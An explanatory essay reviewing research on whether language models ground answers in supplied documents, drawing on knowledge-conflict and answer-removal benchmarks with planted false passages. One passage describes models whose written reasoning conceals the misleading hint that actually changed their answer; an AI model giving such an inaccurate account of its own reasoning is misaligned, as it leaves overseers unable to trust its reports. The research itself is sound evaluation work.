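# Whether language models learn to be faithful to sources or do so only when the prompt cues it

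## What faithfulness to a source means, and two explanations of it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step how probable every possible next token is. It can get an answer from its weights or from its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. They are set by training on a very large body of text, and they let the model state many facts without a document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. The context is the text the model receives along with the question, such as a contract, a page of search results or the output of a software tool. Many products depend on it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a system searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, so that the model can answer from recent or private material that its training didn't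 cover.

Models given a document often answer from it, and there are two main explanations. Training may have given them a general tendency to ground their claims in sources whenever the task calls for it. Or it may have taught them to do so only when the prompt contains particular cues, such as the words "answer only from the context", so that they stop when the wording changes. The behaviour would be less reliable under the second explanation, because people word their requests in ways that no training set fully covers.

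### One question and three passages

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of France?" With no document, a competent model answers "Paris" from its weights. A passage placed before the question might support that answer ("Paris is the capital of France"), contradict it ("The capital of France is London") or have no bearing on it ("Lyon grew rich on silk"). Researchers call the London case a knowledge conflict, because the context contradicts the knowledge stored in the model's weights, known as parametric knowledge.

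A language model's design does not determine in advance whether its answer will follow the passage or its weights when the two conflict. Each new token depends on both the weights and all the preceding text. Components called attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens, so "London" in the passage can raise the probability of "London" in the answer while other parts of the computation favour "Paris". Minder and colleagues reason that a model that handles both cases well must do at least three things, in some order: retrieve the answer from its weights, extract the answer from the passage, and select between them.

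Which selection is right depends on what the user wants. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, cross matching, conflicting and irrelevant passages with three instructions about which source should take priority. Applied to the capital of France, their scheme gives these correct answers:

| Instruction | Paris passage | London passage | Lyon passage |
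|---|---|---|---|
| Use the context only | Paris | London | "I don't know" |
| Context first, memory as a fallback | Paris | London | Paris |
| Memory first, context if unsure | Paris | Paris | Paris |

With the Paris passage, the answer is the same under every instruction, and it would be the same without the passage. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model used the passage or what it learned in training. This is why so much of the research uses false or useless documents.

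### What counts as faithful

An answer is source-faithful when it attributes to a source only what the source supports, and openly marks anything it adds or disputes. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for support. A passage *P* supports a sentence *s* from the answer if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The test allows for inference. In the paper's example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although no sentence in it gives his age.

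*MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, distinguishes two ways an answer can be unfaithful. The answer can contradict the passage, for instance by giving a wrong dose, or it can add a clinical claim that the passage does not support. *MAM-AI* does not count omissions and refusals as unfaithful, since they invent nothing. That definition seems right, but it makes a poor score on its own, because a model that refused every question would never be unfaithful. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in practice. The frontier model with the highest share of supported claims covered less than half of the relevant facts.

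True additions are harder to judge. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct. Maynez and colleagues call material from outside the document an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what is in the document, as when another model described Goldsmith's Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, as a "former London mayor". They were willing to accept extrinsic additions that were true and improved the summary, although over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong. The requirement to mark additions openly avoids both banning such material and accepting it without question,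 since a summary can include the year as long as the reader can tell that it did not come from the article.

Factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from faithfulness with a fabricated text on the magnetic properties of wood, followed by a multiple-choice question about why a tree branch floats. If the model is told to use only the text, the faithful answer is "wood is magnetic", which is false. In the London case, a bare "London" is faithful to the passage but wrong about the world, while "According to the passage, Paris" names the real capital but misreports the passage. A model can meet both standards by answering that the passage gives London but the capital is in fact Paris. Experiments that accept only a one-word answer rule out that reply, which matters when interpreting their scores.

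In AI research, "faithfulness" can also mean that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions the hint. A model could report a document with perfect accuracy and still give a false account of why it relied on that document. Asking a model why it followed the passage therefore will not decide between the two explanations, because the reply is more output that needs explaining.

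### Reading the task and reacting to a marker

An ideal model relies on the document for some questions and on its other knowledge for others. Minder and colleagues imagine a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument. The model should answer from the article. If the user then asks for criticisms of that argument, the model needs to draw on what else it has learned, because an opinion piece can present misleading claims with great authority. Even while criticising the article, the model must not misreport what it says.

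*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) makes the same point across a range of tasks. Copying out a sentence needs no knowledge, while other tasks require the context, the model's own knowledge, or both, with any disagreement between the two explained. The paper found that techniques that increase reliance on the context help on tasks that depend on the context and do harm on tasks that depend on the model's own knowledge. Relying more on documents is therefore not always a better disposition, because how much a model should rely on them depends on what the task means.

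A habit is conditional too, but on something shallower. To see how training could produce either one, it helps to know roughly what post-training does. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and it uses three main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model prompts paired with target answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Minder and colleagues, for example, trained on the same passage and question twice, with "London" as the target after an instruction to listen only to the context and "Paris" after an instruction to ignore it.
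- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers to one prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common variant called GRPO, the model produces several answers to each prompt and the update compares each score with the group's average.

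All of these methods act on answers, and none specifies which feature of the prompt the model should respond to. Suppose every training example that calls for grounding also contains a standard phrase, such as "using only the information provided in the context" from Ming and colleagues' prompts. A model that works out what the user wants will do well on those examples, but so will a model that reacts to the phrase. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut" for a rule like reacting to the phrase, which performs well on the standard benchmark but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Small cues can have large effects in language models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), inserting the word "Okay" early in a response drew out reasoning that the model had learned in training.

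To state the two explanations exactly, let *T* stand for whether the task calls for an answer from the source, and *M* for whether the prompt contains a marker familiar from training. In the imagined training set, *T* and *M* always have the same value.

- **Grounding disposition:** on prompts unlike those in training, the probability of a grounded answer depends on *T* and hardly at all on *M*.
- **Cue-bound habit:** on such prompts, the probability of a grounded answer depends on *M* and hardly at all on *T*.

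The two explanations predict different behavior only where *T* and *M* disagree, and a pair of prompts can show each kind of disagreement. In one kind, the meaning stays the same but the marker is new. A standard prompt is "Context: The capital of France is London. Using only the context, name the capital of France." A prompt with the same meaning and a new marker is "My niece is inventing a Europe for a board game. Her notes have London as the capital of France. Which city do I print on her map as the capital?" The answer to both should be London, taken from the supplied text, but the second prompt has no "Context:" label and no instruction about sources.

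The same marker, here the label "Context:", can take on a new meaning when the request changes. One prompt reads "Context: The capital of France is London. Which city does the context give as the capital?" Another reads "Context: The capital of France is London. A pupil wrote this in a geography test. Which city should the pupil have written?" The label and the passage are the same in both prompts, but the right answer changes from London to Paris.

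Some markers also carry meaning. A "Context:" label is close to pure formatting, but "answer only from the context" is also a request, and deleting it can change what a reasonable reader would take the task to be. If a model then stops following the document, we can't tell whether it lost its cue or read the new prompt correctly, because *T* and *M* changed together. The same ambiguity affects a result in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), where changing only the task framing took models from following the document nearly always to following it 6–71% of the time. A model that reads the task and a model that reacts to stock phrases could both show that drop.

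Philosophers have met a version of this difficulty with dispositions such as fragility. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the standard counterexamples. Packing material can mask a glass's fragility by stopping it from breaking. A sturdy styrofoam dish can mimic a fragile one if a bystander who hates styrofoam tears up any such dish he hears struck. Similarly, a forceful instruction can make a model with no general tendency towards grounding look as if it had one, and a demand for a one-word answer can hide the tendency in a model that would otherwise have flagged the conflict. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the more general point that an AI system's outputs under a sample of conditions do not identify the disposition that produced them.

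### Copying

A third possible explanation is that the model copies a string from nearby text that fits the gap, without using the meaning of the task or a marker.

Language models have a mechanism that could do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If the prompt contains "the capital of France is London" and the answer begins "The capital of France is", such a head makes "London" more likely. These heads work even on sequences of random tokens, so they can work without the model understanding the request.

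Copying does not have to be word for word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that carry over whole words or names by meaning. When they disabled the word-for-word heads in Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. An answer in new wording is therefore weaker evidence of grounding than it seems. Even the Harrison example is less clear-cut than it seems, because the number 25 appears in the paragraph as the day of his birth.

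Copying also scores well on the usual measures of faithfulness, because a source supports a sentence copied from it almost by definition. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that when one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote its own sentences, they were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. A high faithfulness score can therefore come largely from copying, and may be weak evidence that the source supports the sentences the model writes itself.

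A model with a real grounding disposition would still need to copy. It has to get "London" out of the passage, and it may well use the same heads to do so. Copying is a rival explanation only if nothing else controls the process, so that the model outputs whichever fitting string is nearest or most frequent. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gives some reason to take this explanation seriously, since the models it examined favoured repeated paraphrases of one piece of evidence over independent pieces, and gave extra weight to what came first.

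### What each explanation predicts

The example of France's capital shows where the three candidates differ. The last row of the table is for the case where the niece's notes contain only the line about Lyon and its silk.

| Prompt | Grounding disposition | Cue-bound habit | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format, London passage | London | London | London |
| Niece's map, London in the notes | London | Drifts towards Paris | London |
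| "Context:" label, pupil's mistake | Paris | London | London |
| Niece's map, only Lyon in the notes | Points out that the notes give no capital | Paris, without comment | Lyon |

All three candidates predict the same answer in the standard format, so good performance there cannot distinguish between them, however many questions a benchmark contains. Copying and the disposition also predict the same answer for the niece's map when London is in the notes. Passing that case shows that a model does not need the familiar marker, but not that it understood the request.

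The entries are tendencies, and real models may well mix all three. The habit makes no firm prediction about what happens without the cue, except that grounding weakens and the model falls back on whatever it learned in pretraining. A habit can also be broad. If a model has trained on hundreds of prompt formats, most new prompts will resemble something it was trained on, and it will behave much like a model with the disposition. The two can then be distinguished by moving the wording further from anything in training while keeping the task fixed. The rate of grounded answers should hold roughly steady under the disposition but fall with distance under the habit. Under copying, the rate should depend little on the instructions and mostly on whether the passage contains a string that fits, how often the string occurs and where it appears.

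## Experiments in which the document contradicts the model

A direct way to test whether a model uses a document is to make the document contradict the answer the model gives without one. Researchers have run these knowledge-conflict tests since at least 2021. Some models repeat the document's answer almost every time, and others do so less than half the time. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers wrote the document, how well known the facts were, and what else the prompt contained.

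### How the test works

In the basic test, researchers ask a model a question without a document, then add a passage to the prompt that supports a different answer and record which answer the model gives. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), for example, Xie, Zhang and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the Kingdom of France, and it answered Paris. They then had ChatGPT write a passage in which the capital was Néma, with a royal palace and an official government website as supporting evidence. With this passage in the prompt, the model had to choose between Paris, Néma and "uncertain".

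They also used a second model to check that each passage supported its intended answer. To test whether the model's original answer was firm, they showed the model its own explanation of that answer and dropped the question if the answer changed. These and other filters cut PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions built from the Wikidata database, to 7,947 questions for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model.

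The dataset kept the model's wrong answers, because the weights store those too. ChatGPT answered only 44.6% of PopQA questions correctly without a document, so the contradicting passage was sometimes accurate. In one case, the stored answer named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, while the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. A model that often follows the passage is therefore not necessarily misled as often.

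Many studies summarise their results with the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. If *o* is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and *s* the share on which it gives the substitute from the passage, then

memorization ratio = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the planted answer to 50 and something else to 30. Its memorization ratio is 20/70, or about 29%, because the calculation leaves out the 30 other answers. In one test in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 kept its own answer on 2.0% of questions, took the planted one on 56.4% and chose "uncertain" on 41.6%. That works out to a memorization ratio of about 3%, which looks like near-total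 acceptance of the passage even though the model took the planted answer on only 56.4% of questions.

A low ratio can also mean that the model had no stored answer for the passage to override, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found clear cases of this in *Memory vs. Context?*. When a document named a false author for a book, the older GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models almost never gave the true author instead. But those models had 0% recall on the same questions without a document.

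### An early disagreement

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by taking a passage that contained the answer to a question and replacing every mention of the answer with another name, usually one of the same type. In one example, they changed a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 to say Taiwan instead. When asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered Germany.

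Most of their experiments used T5, a text-generating model that they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in it. The 1.5% figure is hard to interpret because they didn't collect answers without a document. They kept the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and it may have taken some of those answers from the passage rather than from memory. The ratio also rose with model size. On questions like those in training, it went from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

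Xie and colleagues reported the opposite tendency two years later. When the prompt contained two fluent passages that both contradicted ChatGPT's answer, its memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7%.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that Longpre's models kept the trained answer about 47% of the time across seven models, while Xie's followed the document about 96% of the time. Neither number summarizes its source well. The text of Longpre and colleagues gives no such 47% average. Its nearest figure is 47.5%, the share of invented answers in a sample of 40 replies that matched neither the original answer nor the substitute. The 96% fits ChatGPT on PopQA. Across all eight models in Xie and colleagues' study, the memorization ratio (how often a model kept its trained answer over the document's) ran from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, with an average of about 5%. On StrategyQA, a set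 of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, the average was about 18%, and Vicuna-7B reached 44.9%. The two studies' results did point in different directions, but neither study measured the 49-point gap between them.

Xie and colleagues attributed the difference to coherence, since swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage supporting the old answer. They also tested substitution on the models they were studying, which is better evidence than a comparison between papers. This produced sentences such as one saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, to which ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 were especially likely to keep the stored answer with passages like this, and much less likely to do so with fluent ones. Xie and colleagues describe this as sticking to memory despite a clear instruction. But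 their prompt for this setting asked for an answer according to the given information "and your knowledge", so it's debatable whether answering Washington D.C. violated the instruction at all.

Coherence can't be the whole explanation, because training can make a model follow even clumsy substitutions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also tested substitutions, using a model trained to read many passages per question, and found memorization ratios below 3.6% on one question set and 8.5% on another. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the ratio fell as the passages used in training became more likely to contain the answer. When they added passages with substituted answers to the training data, the ratio dropped from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on two sets of unfamiliar questions rose by 4 and 7 points.

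### What makes a planted answer persuasive

A model may fail to follow a long passage because it misread the text, so Li and colleagues used evidence of one to three sentences. When a single sentence contradicted its stored answer, GPT-4 kept that answer on 50.0% of questions from Natural Questions, a set about fairly familiar subjects. Repeating the sentence three times cut the rate to 17.3%, and following it with two paraphrases cut it to 11.3%. Three sentences of elaboration had less effect, lowering the rate from 48.8% to 39.9% on a slightly smaller set of questions.

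The order of the answer options also affects the results. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues listed the stored answer first, and Llama2-7B kept it on 0.4% of PopQA questions. When they listed the planted answer first, the model kept its stored answer on 59.4%. GPT-4's rate barely changed on Natural Questions. For a small model, a multiple-choice conflict test may therefore largely measure a preference for one position in the list.

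In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) let models answer freely and varied the size of the error in the document. Their 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, substantially or absurdly, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. When a model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the error 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. All the models they analysed followed the document less often as the error grew.

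Plausibility also affected older models. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name or place, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models they tested rely more on the context, by 1 to 57 percentage points.

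This sensitivity is useful to someone checking a drug dose, but not to someone who only asks what a leaflet says.

### How well known the fact is

Li and colleagues measured the strength of a stored answer by asking each question in seven different wordings and grouping the answers that agreed. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, memory strength is

*S* = Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

The score is 0 if all seven answers agree, about −0.68 if they split four to three, and about −1.95 if they all differ. All six models used the stored answer more often when their memory was stronger. This helps explain why GPT-4 kept its answer on 50.0% of Natural Questions items but only 13.3% of PopQA items, many of which concern obscure subjects.

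In *ClashEval*, models followed the document less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer without it. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject. The researchers also tried a simple correction, which compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, after adjusting for the different scales, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, so its probabilities evidently contained information about which source was right that its ordinary answers did not fully reflect.

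How often a country is mentioned in ordinary text is a rough measure of how firmly a model has stored its capital. Fouilhé and colleagues put false capitals for 218 countries in documents and estimated how often each country's name occurs in ordinary text. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the true capital noticeably more often for frequently mentioned countries. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, although their frequency estimates may also differ from the model's training data.

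These gradients fit poorly with a pure grounding disposition. How well known a fact is should make no difference when the user plainly wants the document's answer, but if the user wants the truth, it makes sense to demand more from a document that contradicts something well established. Many conflict tests don't make clear which the user wants.

### When the model has already answered

Stored knowledge has more influence when something in the prompt supports it. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA (how often it kept its stored answer over the contradicting one) was 8.9% when two passages contradicted the stored answer and 65.4% when one supported it and one contradicted it. The supporting passage didn't need to be long. When ChatGPT had a passage for each answer, it chose the planted answer, which contradicted its stored knowledge, 56.7% of the time. Cutting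 the planted passage down to its bare answer reduced that to 18.8%, but cutting the supporting passage the same way hardly changed the result.

Most of these results come from models from 2024 or earlier. *Three Regimes* tested newer models on 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each planted document was a single assertive sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis actually directed.

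In the simplest condition, the prompt contained the planted sentence and the question. In a second, the prompt began with the model's previous answer, in the form "You said". A third used a real conversation, in which the question was followed by the model's own answer in its own turn, and then by a message with the planted sentence and the question again. The table shows how often each model adopted the planted answer.

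| Model | Sentence alone | After "You said" | After its own earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

*Three Regimes* attributes the drop for Claude and GPT-5.5 in the last column to the structure of the conversation, on the grounds that nothing else changed, but the wording changed too. The final message in the conversation begins "New source disagrees", which the "You said" prompt doesn't include. Those words signal that there is a dispute to settle, which could by itself make the model more cautious. Running the conversation without them, and the "You said" prompt with them, would separate the two effects.

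A simpler explanation, that GPT-5.5 copies the trained answer from an earlier answer in the context, looks unlikely. The "You said" prompt also puts the trained answer into the context, yet GPT-5.5 followed the planted sentence almost as often as before.

The subject's fame had the most effect in the conversation condition. Claude followed the planted sentence on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0%, and Llama's from 84.6% to 53.8%. Gemini's rate hardly changed, although it could disregard the sentence when instructed to use its own knowledge. When the sentence appeared alone, fame had a large effect only on Llama. Some of Llama's resistance was reasonable for another reason, because the randomly chosen answers could be implausible, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator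 Rand Paul.

Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the percentages. The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so the planted sentence often contradicted an answer that was already wrong or weak. The scoring also sorted replies by whether they followed the sentence, kept the trained answer or did neither, with no separate category for replies that reported the disagreement and gave both answers. Such a reply is arguably the most faithful one when the model is told that a new source disagrees.

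### Following, reading and copying

Following a false document can count as a success in one test and a failure in another. *ClashEval* marks a model wrong when it abandons a correct answer for a false one in the document. *FaithEval*, whose magnetic-wood question appeared earlier, counts following the false document as correct because its prompts tell the model to use only the context.

The counterfactual part of *FaithEval* has about 1,000 questions that come with invented evidence for a false answer. Ming and colleagues adapted the questions from school science problems, and a language model wrote several paragraphs of evidence for each false answer. The best model from each of seven organisations scored between 30.3% and 76.8% on this part combined with two others, which cover missing and inconsistent evidence. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

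A high score on the counterfactual part would not show why the model gave the planted answers, because every prompt uses the standard format, in which a disposition, a habit and copying all predict the same answer. Copying would be especially easy here because Ming and colleagues kept a passage only if it contained every word of the planted answer, and they designed the passages not to support the other options. A program that picked the option that shared the most words with the passage might do quite well. The same three explanations fit the near-100% rates for a single planted sentence in *Three Regimes*.

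Some variations on the planted sentence, such as repeating it, give more evidence about copying. Stating a false capital twice adds no information, but it led every Pythia model that Fouilhé and colleagues tested to choose that capital 85–97% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have responded similarly to repeated sentences in Li and colleagues' experiment. A reader might take repetition as emphasis, but a mechanism that responds to how often a string occurs would produce the same effect without interpreting the text.

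Negation is a better test of whether a model understands the document or only copies from it. Fouilhé and colleagues changed sentences of the form "The capital of Poland is London" to say that the capital is *not* London. A model that understood the sentence should become less likely to answer London, while one that copied a nearby city name might still give that answer. The change had little effect on the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, but it reduced the largest model's preference for the city in the sentence by 42 percentage points. That model has 12 billion parameters. The small model therefore seems largely to copy without regard to meaning, while the large model seems to take the negation into account.

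Even in the Pythia family, not all the results fit the simplest version of copying, in which the model repeats the nearest suitable string. In one comparison, the prompts included 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells. The 2.8-billion-parameter model chose the false capital stated in the prompt 92.5% of the time when the prose separated the false statement from the question, but only 40.7% of the time when the statement came immediately before the question.

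Finally, changing the wording around the question could reverse the outcome even when the planted sentence stayed the same. Qwen3-14B never favoured the true capital in a plain question-and-answer layout, but favoured it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". This could be a strong effect of a surface cue, but it could also result from reading the prompt well, since people use "of course" to introduce common knowledge.

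## Experiments that remove the answer from the document

When a document contradicts a model's own answer, the model can still copy the document's answer, so grounding and copying produce the same reply. Deleting only the answer from the document makes the replies differ. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a passage about private schooling that dates the start of compulsory education in Massachusetts to 1852, and ask for that year. Their edited version removes only the words "in Massachusetts in 1852" and still includes four Supreme Court cases from 1923, 1925, 1972 and 1976.

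A model that grounds its answers should now reply that the passage doesn't give the year. A model that ignores the passage may answer 1852, which it almost certainly learned in training. Giving the correct answer after researchers have removed it from the context is called leakage. A model that only copies might give one of the court dates instead, because the correct year is no longer in the passage.

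The test also needs the unedited passage, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on the edited ones. Many older tests lack this comparison. *SQuAD 2.0*, for example, mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, but *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that the unanswerable ones have no answerable counterparts. A model could therefore do well by reacting to how the questions are worded. In a paired test, the question, the instruction and most of the text are the same for both passages.

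### Scoring a pair

Zhang and colleagues built the Pairwise Faithfulness Benchmark, a set of 3,344 pairs. For 1,000 questions that need facts from several passages, they replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one. For the other 2,344 pairs, a language model rewrote the passage to remove or blur the answer, and two postgraduate students discarded rewrites that still supported the answer. Of these pairs, 762 use questions that need only one passage, 791 are based on true passages, and 791 are based on counterfactual ones.

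The prompt tells every model to use only the supplied contexts, not to guess, and to output "I don't know" if they are insufficient. Another model then labels each reply correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). If *y⁺* is the label with the full passage and *y⁻* the label with the edited one, the main measures are:

- Over-answering = P(*y⁻* is C or W)
- Over-abstention = P(*y⁺* is IDK)
- Leakage = P(*y⁻* is C)
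- Decision accuracy = P(*y⁺* is C or W, and *y⁻* is IDK)
- Strict accuracy = P(*y⁺* is C, and *y⁻* is IDK)

Decision accuracy asks only whether the model answered and abstained at the right times. Strict accuracy also requires the answer to be right. Here is how some possible replies to the Massachusetts question would score:

| Reply to full passage | Reply to edited passage | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
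| 1852 | I don't know | Decision and strict accuracy |
| 1972 | I don't know | Decision accuracy |
| 1852 | 1852 | Over-answering and leakage |
| 1852 | 1925 | Over-answering |
| I don't know | I don't know | Over-abstention |

Some real replies are harder to classify. In one counterfactual pair, the full passage states that the singer Camila Cabello, born in Havana, is a native speaker of Catalan. In its reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B noted the inconsistency, but it answered Catalan, as instructed. When the sentence about Catalan was removed, it inferred from her birthplace that she probably spoke Spanish, and answered Spanish.

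Zhang and colleagues describe this as a typical leakage failure, but their formula doesn't count it, because the reference answer for the pair is Catalan and "Spanish" gets the label W. The formula will therefore rarely count true answers from memory as leakage on counterfactual pairs, which make up one of the four subsets in each average. That probably makes the average leakage figures about a quarter too low.

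It's also debatable how much of the answer came from memory, since the edited passage still mentions Havana. A reply such as "the passage doesn't say, but her birthplace suggests Spanish" would be faithful to the source, but the labelling rules would count it as over-answering because it gives a concrete answer after the disclaimer. That is fair for testing whether the model follows the instruction not to guess, but stricter than needed for testing whether it misreports its source.

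### Most models answer anyway

Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 models they tested over-answered substantially more than they over-abstained. Their averages show this for 34, the exceptions being both Olmo models, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The total of 39 also counts 12 models twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. With both corrections, most models still fit the pattern.

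The models are all open-weight, with at most 70 billion parameters. These are the averages over the four subsets for some of them:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
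| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |

Most of these models answer fewer questions when the evidence is removed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 91.3% of questions with the full passage and 48.7% with the edited one. The drop was much smaller for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking on, from 98.8% to 84.3%.

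Thinking mode, in which a model writes extended reasoning before its answer, raised the over-answering rate for 10 of the 12 models tested with and without it, often by 15 to 35 percentage points. Qwen3.5-2B hardly changed, and Qwen3.5-9B improved enough to achieve the highest strict accuracy of all. It's unclear why the 9B model differed so much from the 4B and 27B models in the same family, which both got worse. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison is between more and less reasoning.

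Leakage tends to grow with size within a model family. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are more likely to rely on their internal knowledge, but larger models also have more of it. If a model knows a share *K* of the answers, and gives a share *U* of those when the passage lacks them, then

leakage ≈ *K* × *U*

A model that can answer 20% of the questions from memory, and does so for half of those, has a leakage rate of 10%. If a larger model can answer 40% from memory and also does so for half, its rate is 20%, though it is no more likely to use an answer it remembers. The benchmark has no closed-book run, in which the model answers without any passage, so *K* is unknown. Over-answering as a whole fell from 48.7% to 29.2% between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which also suggests that greater knowledge explains at least part of the trend.

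Leakage also doesn't account for most over-answering. Dividing one average by the other for each model family shows that only 15–41% of the answers to edited passages were correct by the benchmark's labels. Some of the rest will be cases like "Spanish", and others may be guesses or strings copied from the remaining text. Checking how many of the wrong answers appear in the edited passage would help to separate these.

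Models also do worse on pairs than on either half, though some drop is unavoidable because strict accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two separate scores. On the questions that need only one passage, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.4% correctly with the full passage and declined 54.6% with the edited one. It got both right on 39.5% of pairs, close to the 40.0% expected if the two outcomes were unrelated. So the model was about as likely to decline when the answer was missing whether or not it had answered correctly from the full passage.

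### The same lean in other tests

An earlier paper, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found a similar tendency to answer in larger commercial models. It calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. When the context was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained.

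Leading models also answered correctly 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. Some correct answers remained after Joren and colleagues excluded questions that the models could answer without any context. Evidently, an incomplete passage can help a model reach an answer that it could not have reached from the passage or its memory alone. Joren and colleagues consider this desirable, since their ideal model combines the passage with what it knows. The Pairwise Faithfulness Benchmark would count the same answer as leakage, because its prompt forbids outside knowledge.

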